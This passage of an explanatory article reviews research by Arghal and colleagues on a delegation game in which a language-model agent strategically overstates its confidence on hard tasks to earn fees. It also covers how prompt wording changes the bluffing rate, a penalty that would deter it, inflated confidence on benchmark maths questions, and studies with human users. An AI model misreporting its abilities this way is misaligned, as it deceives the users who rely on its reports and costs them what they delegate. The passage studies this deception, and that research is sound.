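The model's payoff estimates help explain why it bluffed less than it should have. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the estimates imply an average probability of only 68 per cent that she would. When the model's reputation would have survived a failure, they imply an expected payment of only 44 per cent of the next round's fee, although the model was certain to receive the full amount.

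In some of these situations the model truthfully reported that a task was hard, and its estimates implied that bluffing would cost it 30 per cent of the next fee, when the true cost was zero. It seems to have been honest partly because it misjudged the risk, so a model with the same goal but better forecasts might bluff more.

The reports also usually matched the model's estimates. In the 2,746 cases where the estimates favoured one report, the model chose that report 95 per cent of the time. In the other 1,253 cases, the estimates were exactly tied. However, the model wrote its estimates and its report in the same answer, so it may have chosen the report first and produced figures to fit.

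### What the bluffing costs, and what might reduce it

A user who delegates an easy task gains 0.25 on average compared with doing it herself, and one who delegates a hard task loses 0.45. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are easy, and that a strategic agent reports high confidence on all of the easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the hard ones. If the user delegates whenever the agent reports high confidence, she gains 12.5 from the easy tasks and loses 12.6 on the 28 hard ones, which leaves her slightly worse off than if she had done every task herself.

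Arghal and colleagues calculate that across all the situations, in which some agents are honest, a user who believed every report would lose 68 per cent of what she would have gained with honest agents. If she knew how often strategic agents bluff, she would recover less than a third of this loss, because she still could not tell which high reports were true. About two thirds of the loss comes from the second round, in which the researchers assumed that strategic agents always bluff.

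Arghal and colleagues find that the form of the question affects how often the model bluffs, though they do not test a remedy designed to make agents honest. When the prompt asked for the report alone, the model bluffed on 83 per cent of hard tasks. When it had to consider the consequences in both rounds first, the rate was 62 per cent, and with the four payoff estimates it was 56 per cent. The user's calculated loss ranged from 85 to 68 per cent across the prompts. Changing the question requires no retraining, but they point out that a provider could also use hidden instructions to increase misreporting.

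Another approach is to penalize false claims. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares agents' advertised abilities to goods that buyers cannot inspect, and concludes that screening stops exaggeration only once agents lose more from screening than they gain by exaggerating. In the last round of the Confidence Game, a penalty of 0.12 for each failed task would be just enough to deter bluffing. A bluff on a hard task would lose the agent 0.002 on average, while an honest high report on an easy task would still earn 0.082. However, the user in the game cannot impose such a penalty.

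### Real questions with unknown answers

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. The model answered each question once with no mention of a game and once as a strategic agent in the first round, and stated its confidence from 0 to 1 both times. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

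| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

Overconfidence doubled in the game, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher stated confidence. In separate tests, the researchers shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers and removed the instruction to reason, and accuracy still fell each time. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, which tested models on whether to answer a question or delegate it, also describes models that, during a game, wrongly answered questions they had answered correctly outside it.

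The confidence reports also became less useful in the game. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90 were correct 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent in it. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 1.0.

When the model's confidence was below 0.60 on the plain question, it reported at least 0.60 in the game 65 per cent of the time. This is close to the 62 per cent for hard tasks under a similar prompt in the first experiment. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because a model's confidence can vary between attempts and the researchers selected questions on which it had been low. Asking the plain question twice would show how much the model's confidence varies.

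### Agents that misjudge themselves and users who are people

The theory and the main experiment assume that the agent knows its chance of success exactly, but real agents often don't. The mathematics test showed overconfidence even without a fee, and *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* found that models tended to act overconfidently on reasoning questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports differences between models of similar capability, and suggests that the training they receive after learning to predict text may affect how well they assess themselves.

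An agent that sincerely overrates itself can send the same reports as one that bluffs, and the user loses just as much by believing it. A user who treated failures as evidence of dishonesty would therefore misjudge the sincere agent. A penalty for failure would not correct that agent's mistake unless the agent learned from it. The game has no sincerely overconfident agents, since its honest agents are always accurate.

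None of Arghal and colleagues' experiments involved human users, who may not apply a 60 per cent threshold or revise their beliefs correctly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. It also describes a study in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants checked a model's answers more or less depending on how its uncertainty was presented.

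The game does not give users the option of checking. Arghal and colleagues cite a pilot study by Doula and colleagues in which 180 people could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to verify it. Feedback after each item, together with a scoring rule for the participants, roughly halved how often they accepted wrong recommendations without checking. The AI reported its confidence in a fixed way, so the study could not show whether a strategic agent would become more honest if it expected users to check.
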